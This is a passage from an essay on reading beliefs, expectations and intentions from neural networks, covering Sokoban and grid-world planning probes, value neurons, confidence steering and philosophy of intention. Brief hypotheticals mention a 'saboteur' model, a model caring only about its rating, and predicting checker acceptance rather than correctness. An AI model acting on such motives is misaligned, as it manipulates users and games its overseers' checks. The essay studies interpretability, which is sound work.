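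In some levels, Bush and colleagues saw the decoded plan first follow an obvious but blocked route, then change to a longer one that worked. They take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. But switching to a fallback when a route is blocked counts as evaluation only if the network compares the two routes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished plans from search. They called any sequence of future actions a plan, and used "search" only for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Their probe predicted over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead. On hard levels, changing the network's activations sent a box in a chosen new direction 49 percent of the time, or 83 percent if success in any of the three other directions counted. But they found no sign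 that the network represented two plans at the same time or attached a value to each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

A year later, some of the same researchers found two plans at once in the same network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's channels instead of using probes to read the plan. Each channel has one unit per square of the board, and many channels stand for movement in one direction. If the "right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will go right. The network solved 58 percent fewer levels when they wiped the memory of these path channels, and 11 percent fewer when they wiped the memory of the remaining channels.

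They could then read from the weights how the network builds a plan. Activity starts at the boxes and the targets, and the connections between channels extend it one square at a time from both ends. Obstacles such as walls contribute negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. One level had two equally good routes for a box, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both were active at first, but the channels for different directions inhibit each other, and within two steps the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

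The Sokoban network therefore represents a rejected option, though only briefly. The 2024 probes may have missed this because they learned from moves the player eventually made, and their data left out the first five steps of each level, when the network settles a choice between options like this one.

The connections that extend a path are also the clearest known case of any of these networks representing an outcome as depending on an option. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and pushing it down moves it one square down. The network applies this both to pushes it makes and to pushes it later rejects.

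Whether the network evaluates the competing routes depends on what makes one route stronger than another. Taufeeque and colleagues liken a route's strength to a value function, a score for how good it would be to take an action in a given position. The strength rises when the route reaches a target and falls when it runs into an obstacle, but it does not take length into account, even though every step reduces the player's reward. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. In some ties, the network chooses "down" because the connections for "down" happen to be stronger than those for "right". The network therefore does compare the routes' results, but only roughly, by whether each route gets the box to a target.

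Scores of this kind pose another difficulty for an interpreter, because a value function combines how likely an outcome is with how much it is worth. If a network stored only the product *v* · P(O if A) for each option, it could choose well, but we couldn't read off what it expected. We can read this off the Sokoban network because its path channels also show where each box would go.

### Paths that small language models leave out

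*Internal Planning in Language Models* comes closest to addressing the same question about language models. It studies small models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3, trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Some were trained to predict the next token, as usual, and others to predict several tokens at once.

The researchers wanted to avoid probes, which might learn to do part of the work themselves, so they measured mutual information. For two variables A and B, this is

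$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between A and B is zero if they are independent, and it grows the more one reveals about the other. Activations have too many dimensions to directly estimate the probabilities needed to calculate it, so the researchers trained a separate network to summarize each block of activations as one entry in a fixed list of codes. They then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. This compression discards information, so the estimates are meaningful only when compared with others from the same experiment.

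To see how far ahead the models compute, the researchers compared the code for all the activations on the prompt with the code for the final-layer state behind each later token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information shared by the two codes fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, each prompt listed the connections in a random graph, in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On this task, however, the prompt activations stayed informative about later steps. When the path had two nodes between start and goal, the activations contained more information about the second than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

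To look for unchosen options, they built graphs with two correct paths and a decoy, none of which shared any nodes apart from the fixed ends. On graphs the model solved, they calculated

$$\frac{I(\text{prompt activations};\ \text{correct path not taken})}{I(\text{prompt activations};\ \text{decoy path})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the activations carry more information about the other correct answer than about the decoy.

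| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

*Internal Planning in Language Models* calls this branch awareness. In the terms used here, it is a selective list of continuations that favours correct paths over incorrect ones. A model that solves such graphs must identify which nodes connect to the goal, and that alone might leave traces of both correct paths in its activations. The researchers didn't block the chosen path to see whether the model switched to the other, so the result isn't evidence of a fallback.

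This design also could not show whether a model judges one correct path better than the other, because both lead to the same goal in the same number of steps. Only the decoy has a different result. A model that compared results would have to represent the decoy as failing, but the study uses the decoy only as the baseline in the ratio. A graph with a good path and a worse one that still reached the goal would be a better test.

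### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a full-sized language model in a setting closer to Sokoban. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers, a grid written out with one token per square. The model had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made optimal moves 97 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 percent of the time on 15 by 15 grids.

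They first tried to recover the model's map from its activations on the last few tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning. The probe took these activations and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. A small neural network was right about 70 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the grid's size. At the grid size where the neural network did best, a linear probe was right 39 percent of the time. The decoded maps are blurry and usually mark several squares around the true goal as the goal, but the most likely one is on average less than two squares from the true goal.

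The blur could explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent on average were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that in many of these cases the model was pursuing the goal with a faulty map. The percentage is hard to judge by itself, though, because two of the four directions on an open grid often lead closer to the goal, so even a random move would often be right on the decoded map.

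They then trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The table shows how often the best version predicted every move correctly up to a given point.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning |
| First seven moves | 3.8% | Lower than before reasoning |

Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1 percent of the time. But paths on a grid often run straight, so a decoder that had learned only the rough direction of the goal could do much better than chance by repeating one move. Predicting all the moves at once prevents the decoder from building on its earlier guesses, but not from repeating a move. The longer plans are therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out a route.

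After the model had reasoned in text, plans of up to four moves were easier to decode from its activations, but longer plans and the map were harder, with map accuracy falling from 75 to 60 percent. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings towards choosing an action. It is also possible that the model no longer needs to keep the map and the route in those activations because it can attend to what it has written about them. It might then compare two routes mainly in writing, and a probe on the last few tokens would miss most of the comparison.

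The researchers tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing these activations with ones from grids where they had moved the goal or the agent, but this mostly failed. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes read the map had no effect, so nobody has shown that the model uses what the probes found there.

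The plan decoder learned only from moves the model made, so it couldn't have found a rejected route. At best, the study decodes a rough version of a single plan. One of its purely behavioural tests would have been better suited to looking for a rejected route. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. Expectations about reaching the goal can't explain this preference, since neither route was faster. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model prefers the key because it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. But they trained their probes on ordinary grids, so we don't know whether the model represented the route it didn't take.

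### From games to language models

The type of network doesn't explain why the evidence from games is so much better. Leela is a transformer about the size of a very small language model, and it seems to compare at least some lines of play within a single pass. So nothing about transformers in general rules out comparing alternatives by evaluating their outcomes. Jenner and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof that doesn't support immediate conclusions about large language models.

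Training is a more important difference. Leela learned to imitate the results of a search program that used an earlier version of the network to compare many lines of play. The Sokoban network earned more reward when it chose a better route. As with backward planning, training to predict existing text may do little to encourage such comparisons, but language models that learn by reinforcement to solve problems or use tools might make them. The grid-world study used a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, but didn't test whether it makes these comparisons.

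The game networks are also much easier to search. Each square of the board has its own set of activations, so the researchers knew where a future move was likely to show up, and they could work out from the rules what would follow each alternative. Language models have no known equivalent set of activations for each possible answer, which may explain part of the gap in the evidence. Conversations also have no rules that fix the result. If the model hadn't mentioned the almonds, what followed would have depended on the user.

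## Predicting effects beyond the model's own text

A user's reply to a model's warning about almonds comes from outside the model but appears in the same transcript as the warning. Language models learn by predicting transcripts, so the natural place to look for their expectations about the outside world is the probabilities they assign to what follows their own output. The desires people would most want to know about in a model concern effects outside its own text, such as what a user decides, what a tool returns, whether a test passes or how high a reward is, rather than ends within that text, such as a planned rhyme.

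### Reading expectations from the next observation

When a model works with tools, its transcript alternates between actions and observations. The model writes a command, the computer prints a result, and the model writes another command. A model that has learned from complete transcripts can predict both kinds of text. After a history h and an action a, it gives each possible observation o a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the observation's tokens:

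$$P(o \mid h, a) = \prod_j P(o_j \mid h, a, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

Measuring an outcome contrast takes little more than this. In the cake example, researchers could end one copy of the conversation with the warning and another with the advice on slicing. They could then have the model write a hundred user replies to each and count those in which the user gives up the cake. They need many samples because a user could say this in many ways. If the counts were 90 and 30, the model's contrast would be 0.6. This method, forced continuation, works even for options the model would never have chosen.

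The result is a conditional probability, so it may reflect a correlation instead of an effect, for example if cautious users tend to receive more warnings. This problem largely disappears when the writer of the actions saw only what is in the transcript, because then nothing hidden can have influenced both the action and the reply. Commands from another language model usually meet this condition, but advice from people often doesn't, since an adviser may have seen that a customer looked worried.

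Some effects also leave no trace in the next observation. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file changes the computer but may print nothing. Similarly, a user can thank a model for its warning and still eat the cake. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) objects that training on observations teaches a model to predict whatever the environment reveals, whether or not it matters for the next decision. In its experiments, models acted better when their training targets addressed their own uncertainties about the situation.

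Language models can learn to predict observations in varied settings. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that does this in seven domains, including web search, software engineering and Android phones. In one example, the model must infer from the sizes of a script's arrays that the script will run out of memory, and write the error message. But when such a model acts as a simulator for a separate agent, its expectations are not the agent's.

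### When training leaves the observations out

Developers who fine-tune a model as an agent usually compute the loss only on the tokens the agent writes. The model reads the observations but pays no penalty for failing to predict them. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested what this does to the model's predictions. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 sessions at a computer terminal, using the loss

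$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\,\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda |\mathcal{O}|}$$

where 𝒜 contains the positions of the action tokens and 𝒪 those of the observation tokens. With λ = 0, the standard method, the model learns only from the actions. With λ = 1, it learns from both.

They then measured how well the models predicted the observations in 300 held-out sessions. The action-only model did worse than the original model across most of the observation, and the model trained on both actions and observations did better. Yet action-only training raised the share of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 terminal tasks that the models solved in a single attempt, from 1.2 to 4.5 percent at the smaller size and from 2.7 to 9.2 percent at the larger. The models trained on both scored 4.4 and 7.9 percent. A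 model can therefore get better at acting while its output distribution gets worse at predicting what its actions lead to.

The action-only model might still have expected a command to fail, and represented this in its activations, even if it could no longer write out the error message. Zhang and colleagues measured only the predicted text, so they couldn't have detected such a representation.

Learning to predict observations improved most results after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for completing tasks. The smaller model trained on both action and observation tokens then solved 7.2 percent of terminal tasks in one attempt, compared with 5.6 percent for the action-only model. On a code-editing benchmark unlike anything in its training, it scored 13.9 percent, compared with 9.7 percent. The larger model trained on both kinds of token did slightly worse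 than its action-only counterpart on terminal tasks with a single attempt (11.0 against 12.3 percent), but better when it needed only one success in sixteen attempts (27.0 against 23.6 percent).

The model may have learned to choose commands by what it expected them to do. But observation training also led the models to try a wider range of commands, which might explain the gain without any use of predictions. Making the action-only model's sampling more random did not close the gap, so variety in general isn't enough, though variety in the right places could be. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) includes a control that trains a model on observations that don't match the actions. If that helped just as much, the content of the predictions could hardly explain the gain.

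Prediction can also interfere with action. *ECHO* (2026) adds observation prediction to reinforcement learning and finds that too much of it can make an agent's runs collapse into actions whose results are easy to predict but useless. An interpreter might credit such an agent with a desire for predictable output, although the collapse was a side effect of its training.

### Expecting to be right

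Researchers looking inside models for expectations have mostly studied one outcome, whether the coming answer will be correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded six models' activations at the last token of each trivia question, before the models answered. For each model, they took the average activation on questions it got right, subtracted the average on questions it got wrong, and used the result as a direction for correctness. For Llama 3.3 70B, this direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.77 on questions about Olympic medals. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

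They also tested whether such probes detect only features of the question. They trained classifiers on a separate OpenAI model's representations of the same questions. These representations could show that a question was hard, but not what Llama in particular knew. The classifiers beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe usually did better on other kinds of factual question. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about the model's own knowledge. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" also tended to lie at the low end of the direction.

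A reasoning model's success is harder to predict from the question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, gave GPT-OSS-20B maths problems at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of five answers was right. From low to high effort, the share of problems solved rose from 87 to 92 percent, but the AUROC of a linear probe predicting success from the activations before any reasoning fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe misses. The success of a longer attempt also depends more on steps the model has yet to take.

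In the same study, probes of the model's activations on competition problems predicted the problems' difficulty for students (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Much of what these probes detect is therefore a feature of the problem.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates a fact about the question from a forecast of the answer more sharply. Looped models pass their activations through the same layers several times. A probe trained to predict which multiple-choice option the model would give was instead detecting which option was correct. On 155 wrong answers, it picked the correct option 70 percent of the time and the model's own option only 17 percent. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each answer's own option 54 percent of the time, which is not distinguishable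 from chance.

A probe might even work out the right answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) considers this possibility for probes that recover a correct sum when the model gives a wrong one. These probes are accurate only in the deeper layers, which suggests that they aren't simply adding the numbers, since they could do that as soon as the numbers were available. But the study doesn't claim to have found a clean representation of the right answer.

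Even a perfect forecast of correctness made from the question alone would give the same probability of success whatever the model went on to do. An outcome contrast compares different ways of handling the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets up a suitable comparison by cutting an agent's runs short after one, three, five and ten turns and testing whether a probe ranks successful runs above failed runs of the same task. The study of looped models also made a comparison within questions. Its probe scored 0.655 and a simple classifier of the text so far scored 0.611, a difference that could be due to chance.

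### Value after each step

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for expected reward at every point in an answer. They define the value of a partial answer s as

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r \mid s\,]$$

where the reward r is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if not. Unlike a forecast from the question, this can supply an outcome contrast. If s + a is the text after the model adds a, and s + b the text after it adds b, then V(s + a) − V(s + b) is the difference between the two options in the chance of ending up correct.

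They trained their probe to match its estimate at each token to its estimate at the next, and its last estimate to the reward. The probe kept most of its accuracy when they cut its input to less than 1 percent of the numbers in a layer. They call the remaining numbers value neurons. They also found neurons that tracked changes in value from one paragraph to the next. In their examples, the activity of one such neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when the model made a logical error.

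To test whether a model needs its value neurons, they set the top 1 percent to zero in one layer at a time. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a maths benchmark fell from 75 percent to an average of 20 percent across four layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the value neurons barely changed factual recall in the one layer where they tested it.

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons might just be the ones with unusually large activations. One of their comparisons gives this worry some support: when they chose neurons with Wanda, a pruning method that takes the size of activations into account, zeroing them lowered accuracy by 27 points in one of the four layers. Also, whatever the model loses when it can no longer do maths need not be an expectation about reward. Testing whether the model chooses by value would require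 raising the estimate for one line of reasoning, lowering it for another, and seeing whether the model switches. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test for such switches.

People, more than the agents themselves, have used the signals found in agents. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reads activations to forecast failure, and a separate program uses the forecast to decide when to stop a run that looks likely to fail. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) finds a direction for step-by-step success in a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B agent and reports that steering along it improved the agent's accuracy. The experiments are preliminary, and better accuracy doesn't show that the agent had compared its options by how likely they were to succeed.

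### Steering confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether expected success affects a choice. The researchers first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four answers and measured each model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second much better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 percent.

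They also steered Gemma 3 27B in the second round. For each question in a separate set, they calculated a margin,

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where C is the probability, after calibration, that the model gives an option. They subtracted the average activations for 25 low-margin questions from those for 25 high-margin ones, and added or subtracted the result while the model answered 500 new questions. It abstained on 66.5 percent of them with the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0 percent with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

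The effect is very large, but what the steering changed is less clear. The margin measures how strongly the model leans towards answering over abstaining. Steering with a vector built from it could increase that leaning directly, making the model answer more often without changing how likely it takes its answer to be correct. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But those confidences are the probabilities that determine the model's choice. Gemma always gave its most probable output in this experiment, so it abstained whenever abstaining was most probable.

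A vector made from the first round, when abstaining wasn't an option, would separate the two explanations better. Kumaran and colleagues used the second round because they wanted the confidence that is active during the decision. Their first result, that confidence measured beforehand predicts abstention, avoids this problem but is only a correlation. As of October 2026, there is suggestive evidence that an expectation of being right guides the choice between answering and abstaining. The evidence that expectations about other effects guide choices is much weaker.

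### One number can serve many desires

Even if a model did choose by an internal estimate of value, we might not know what it wanted. Suppose it gives the warning about the almonds a value of 0.8 and the advice on slicing 0.3, so it warns. The guardian who wants the user to abstain, the saboteur who expects the user to defy the warning, and a model that cares only about its rating could all have these values. The values are enough to guide the choice in each case, but they don't identify which outcome the model wants.

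Xu and colleagues trained their probe on correct answers, so they could describe it as predicting correctness. But that description is ambiguous when an automatic checker determines what counts as correct, because right answers are normally also the ones the checker accepts. A neuron that predicts whether an answer is right will also predict whether the checker accepts it, and vice versa, except when the checker is wrong.

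The number becomes much more informative if we can also read the expected outcomes. For an option A, it would be

$$Q(A) = \sum_i v_i \, P(O_i \mid A)$$

Suppose that the warning has a value of 0.9, with a 0.2 chance that the user abstains and a 0.7 chance of a good rating, and that slicing has a value of 0.6, with a 0.3 chance of each outcome. Then 0.2x + 0.7y = 0.9 and 0.3x + 0.3y = 0.6, where x is the value of the user abstaining and y is the value of a good rating. The only solution is x = y = 1, so the model wants both outcomes equally, even though the user is less likely to abstain after the warning than after slicing. This calculation assumes that the model cares about nothing else, that the values add up and that we know the scale's zero point.

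In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model predicts the next state of a game and the immediate reward for each action under consideration. It writes both predictions in words, so an interpreter can read them. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) looks for outcomes represented inside a model. It shows the model part of a plan followed by an action, and trains a separate probe for each fact that could be true afterwards. The labels come from the rules of the planning problem, so probes like these could cover actions that the model would not have chosen.

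### What competent behaviour reveals

An agent's behaviour can also reveal something about particular outcomes, if we know its goals and it is good at achieving them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem to this effect in *General agents contain world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has many uses. Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, so a map of a game board wouldn't count.

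They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy assigns one action to each combination of history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for any goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

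If these assumptions hold and n is greater than 1, an observer can use the policy alone to calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The bound shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

In the proof, we extract the estimate by offering the agent a kind of bet. Say we want to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. We give the agent a goal that makes it return to s and take action a 100 times. It can succeed by reaching s′ either at most r times or more than r times, and we can tell from its choice of action which outcome it is pursuing. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent pursues "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 70, so we can estimate the probability from the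 value of r at which it switches. A less competent agent may switch early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption of competence. The average error was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem holds for any mechanism, including a table that lists an action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues stress that it establishes a world model "encoded in the agent's policy", not that the agent uses one to plan. An encoded model may be enough for Stalnaker, who defines belief through dispositions to act. It doesn't satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, which requires the system to use a representation in computing its output. Means–end beliefs could therefore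 be implicit in what an agent does across many goals even if no probe finds a separate representation of them.

The theorem also recovers the environment's real probabilities, which may differ from those the agent believes. In a variant, the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model, and the same procedure recovers that model. This is closer to what someone investigating desires would want, but the variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it, so it can't be evidence of either.

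The procedure takes the goals as given. An interpreter could use tasks with known goals to recover a model's expectations, then use those expectations to interpret what it does when nobody has set a goal. This would work only if the model pursued the assigned goals and had the same expectations available in both situations.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely any action is to work. Its choice still shows that the action it takes is at least as likely to reach the goal as the alternatives. Unless the actions are equally likely to work, this gives the direction of the outcome contrast, which is what an interpreter of the cake warning needed.

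A conversation with a language model meets few of the proof's assumptions. The model can't see the user's state of mind, it usually picks its words partly at random, and the user can't unhear a warning. We would also need evidence that the model is competent at the long either-or goals in the proof. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes several of the requirements and extends the result to less general agents. But as Richens and colleagues point out, an imperfect agent need not have learned the probabilities of rare transitions, and some of the effects people worry about most are rare.

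### Expectations that models state

A model may also write down what it expects, for instance that a command will fail or that a user will be grateful. Unlike a single value, such a sentence can name both the option and the outcome. However, it may not reflect the expectation that drives the model's choice. The limited evidence on this comes from models that rated their confidence in a separate prompt, not from full reasoning traces.

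A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it will answer correctly. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B how likely it was to answer correctly, its replies had an AUROC of about 0.5 on four of six sets of questions, while the probe scored between 0.68 and 0.80 on those four. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that most models estimate the length of their coming answers much less accurately than a probe can. But Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored higher than the probe on simple arithmetic, 0.91 to 0.84, which suggests that a capable model can sometimes report more than a given probe detects.

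Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse than output probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for those probabilities. Stated expectations therefore seem to share something with the process that makes the choice. The evidence is correlational, since the models gave their ratings in one prompt and chose whether to abstain in another. A reasoning trace differs because the model reads it while choosing. Even if the trace is wrong about what the model expected before writing it, the expectation stated there could still influence what the model does next.

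## Whether a represented output is a belief, an intention or a prediction about a text

Suppose that, before the model has written anything about the almond cake, a probe shows that a warning is coming. The state the probe detects could be a belief about what the model will do, like a person's belief that they are about to sneeze. It could also be an intention to warn, or a prediction of how a text continues when its author is a careful assistant. Such a prediction needn't be a plan of the model's, just as someone who guesses the next line of a play needn't plan to say it.

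### Direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from intentions by their direction of fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. The two may contain the same words, but the record, like a belief, has to match what the man buys, while the list, like an intention, is what his purchases have to match.

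The distinction matters because an intention comes at the end of means–end reasoning. For example, an agent wants the user to abstain, believes that a warning would bring this about, and so intends to warn. The intention can't also be the belief about what a warning would do, because the agent needed that belief to form the intention. A formal definition by Ward ties the intention with which an agent acts to the reasons for its choice. We have to assume something about what the agent expects before we can attribute such an intention to it.

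Treating the state as a belief that a warning is coming doesn't supply the missing belief either. If A is warning, B is not warning and O is the user abstaining, then

$$P(O) = P(A)\,P(O \mid A) + P(B)\,P(O \mid B)$$

Suppose the model is 99 percent sure that it will warn the user, and its overall probability that the user will abstain is 0.894. The chance of abstaining after a warning is then about 0.9, but the chance without a warning could be anything from 0 to 1, so the outcome contrast could be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.90. The surer the model is of what it will do, the less we can infer from its overall forecast about what it expects to happen otherwise.

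*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a simple method for classifying internal states. Researchers list the typical features of beliefs, desires and intentions, and if a state fits exactly one list, they classify it as that kind of state. The method does not settle how to classify a state that partly fits two lists, as representations of upcoming outputs tend to do.

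### Williams's five marks of intention

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, checks two kinds of representation for five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. The paper was still under review when he explained it in the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

One candidate is the function vector. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small" and then gives "up", a language model will usually answer "down". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues found compact vectors in the activations that cause this kind of behaviour. When the vector for opposites is added, a model given only the word "common" produces "rare". Adding the sum of two vectors sometimes makes the model carry out a more complex task. The other candidate is the output feature,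 such as the "rabbit" feature that Haiku activates before it writes its second line.

| Mark | What it looks like in people | Williams's verdict on the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Intending to put beer in the fridge aims at changing what the fridge contains | Some evidence for both, with complications |
| Distant outcomes | Someone can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years | Fairly strong for both, but over an uncertain range |
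| Abstraction | A dancer intends exact movements; a job seeker may just intend to find well-paid work | Fairly strong for both, but over an uncertain range |
| Commitment | An intention settles on one course and persists unless there is reason to reconsider | The weakest of the five |
| Planning | Intending to take a holiday leads to buying tickets and rules out clashing plans | Fairly strong, mainly for output features |

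Whether a state has a directive function depends partly on what "function" means. In one sense, a part's function is what it does in the system, and both candidates push the model towards certain outputs. In a richer sense, it is what the part is there to do, as the heart is there to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. During training on existing text, a model only predicts the next token and doesn't write anything, so a state that later directs writing might be a side effect of one that was useful for predicting. Williams suggests that whether a model has directive functions in the richer sense might depend on whether its training involved generating text.

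A model processes the whole prompt before it writes, so a function vector active in the middle of the prompt isn't yet directing any output. Williams thinks the same vector might be descriptive at that stage and directive later.

The verdict on abstraction may slightly overstate how abstract function vectors are. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that vectors for the same concept taken from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, pointing in almost unrelated directions. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention whether or not someone supplies a list of answers. The researchers also found "concept vectors" that are more stable across formats.

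Commitment is the weakest mark because Haiku has "rabbit" and "habit" active together, and both influence what it writes. Someone may want to spend next week in Denmark and also in Thailand, but intending to do one normally rules out intending to do the other. Sampling adds to the problem, since a model that usually ends the line with "rabbit" might end it with "habit" on another run. Williams suspects that the problem is fundamental, because language models always have many features active at once and biasing the output is enough for their tasks.

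But a network can start with two candidates active and still settle on one. The Sokoban network also begins with two routes, and the stronger suppresses the other within two steps. In a language model, the text already written may help settle the choice. Once Haiku has written "like a starving", "habit" is a poor ending whatever features are active. The commitment would then depend partly on those words, much as having bought plane tickets helps commit a person to a trip.

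A model can meet the planning mark without having a means–end belief. Williams's evidence includes a feature for rhyming with "it" that activates the feature for "rabbit". He compares this to an end calling up a suitable means. But the causal connection between the two features could exist even if nothing in Haiku represented what writing "rabbit" would achieve.

The overall result is mixed, according to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which Williams wrote with five others, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have proposed as necessary for being an artist.

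### Intentions as a kind of belief

Some philosophers would reject a sharp choice between belief and intention. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman argues that an intention is a belief about what one is going to do, and that this kind of belief tends to make itself true. On his account, people want to know what they are doing, so someone who expects to warn a friend has a motive to do it, because otherwise they would be wrong about themselves.

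If Velleman is right, a state that represents a warning the model is about to write could be both a belief and an intention. The sampler even makes the model's predictions come true, by drawing each token from the model's predicted distribution. But Velleman's agent fulfils its expectation out of a desire for self-knowledge, while the sampler would draw tokens the same way whether or not the model wanted anything.

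Many philosophers reject Velleman's view even for people. In Donald Davidson's example, a man presses hard on a pad to make ten legible carbon copies. He may doubt that the tenth is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. His intention apparently doesn't require believing that he will succeed.

Anscombe thinks that agents know what they are doing without having to observe it, and she calls this practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". One of her examples is a man who moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. His understanding of what he is doing includes this whole order of means and ends.

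Velleman's account would narrow the gap between belief and intention but would not supply the outcome contrast, because "I will warn" is only about the action. A state with the structure Anscombe describes would contain a means–end belief, but as far as anyone has shown, the "rabbit" feature represents the word but not its purpose.

### Predicting an author

The third possibility was that the state is a prediction about a text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text well often requires working out who is writing it. On his account, an author has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and writes an utterance U:

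$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I)$$

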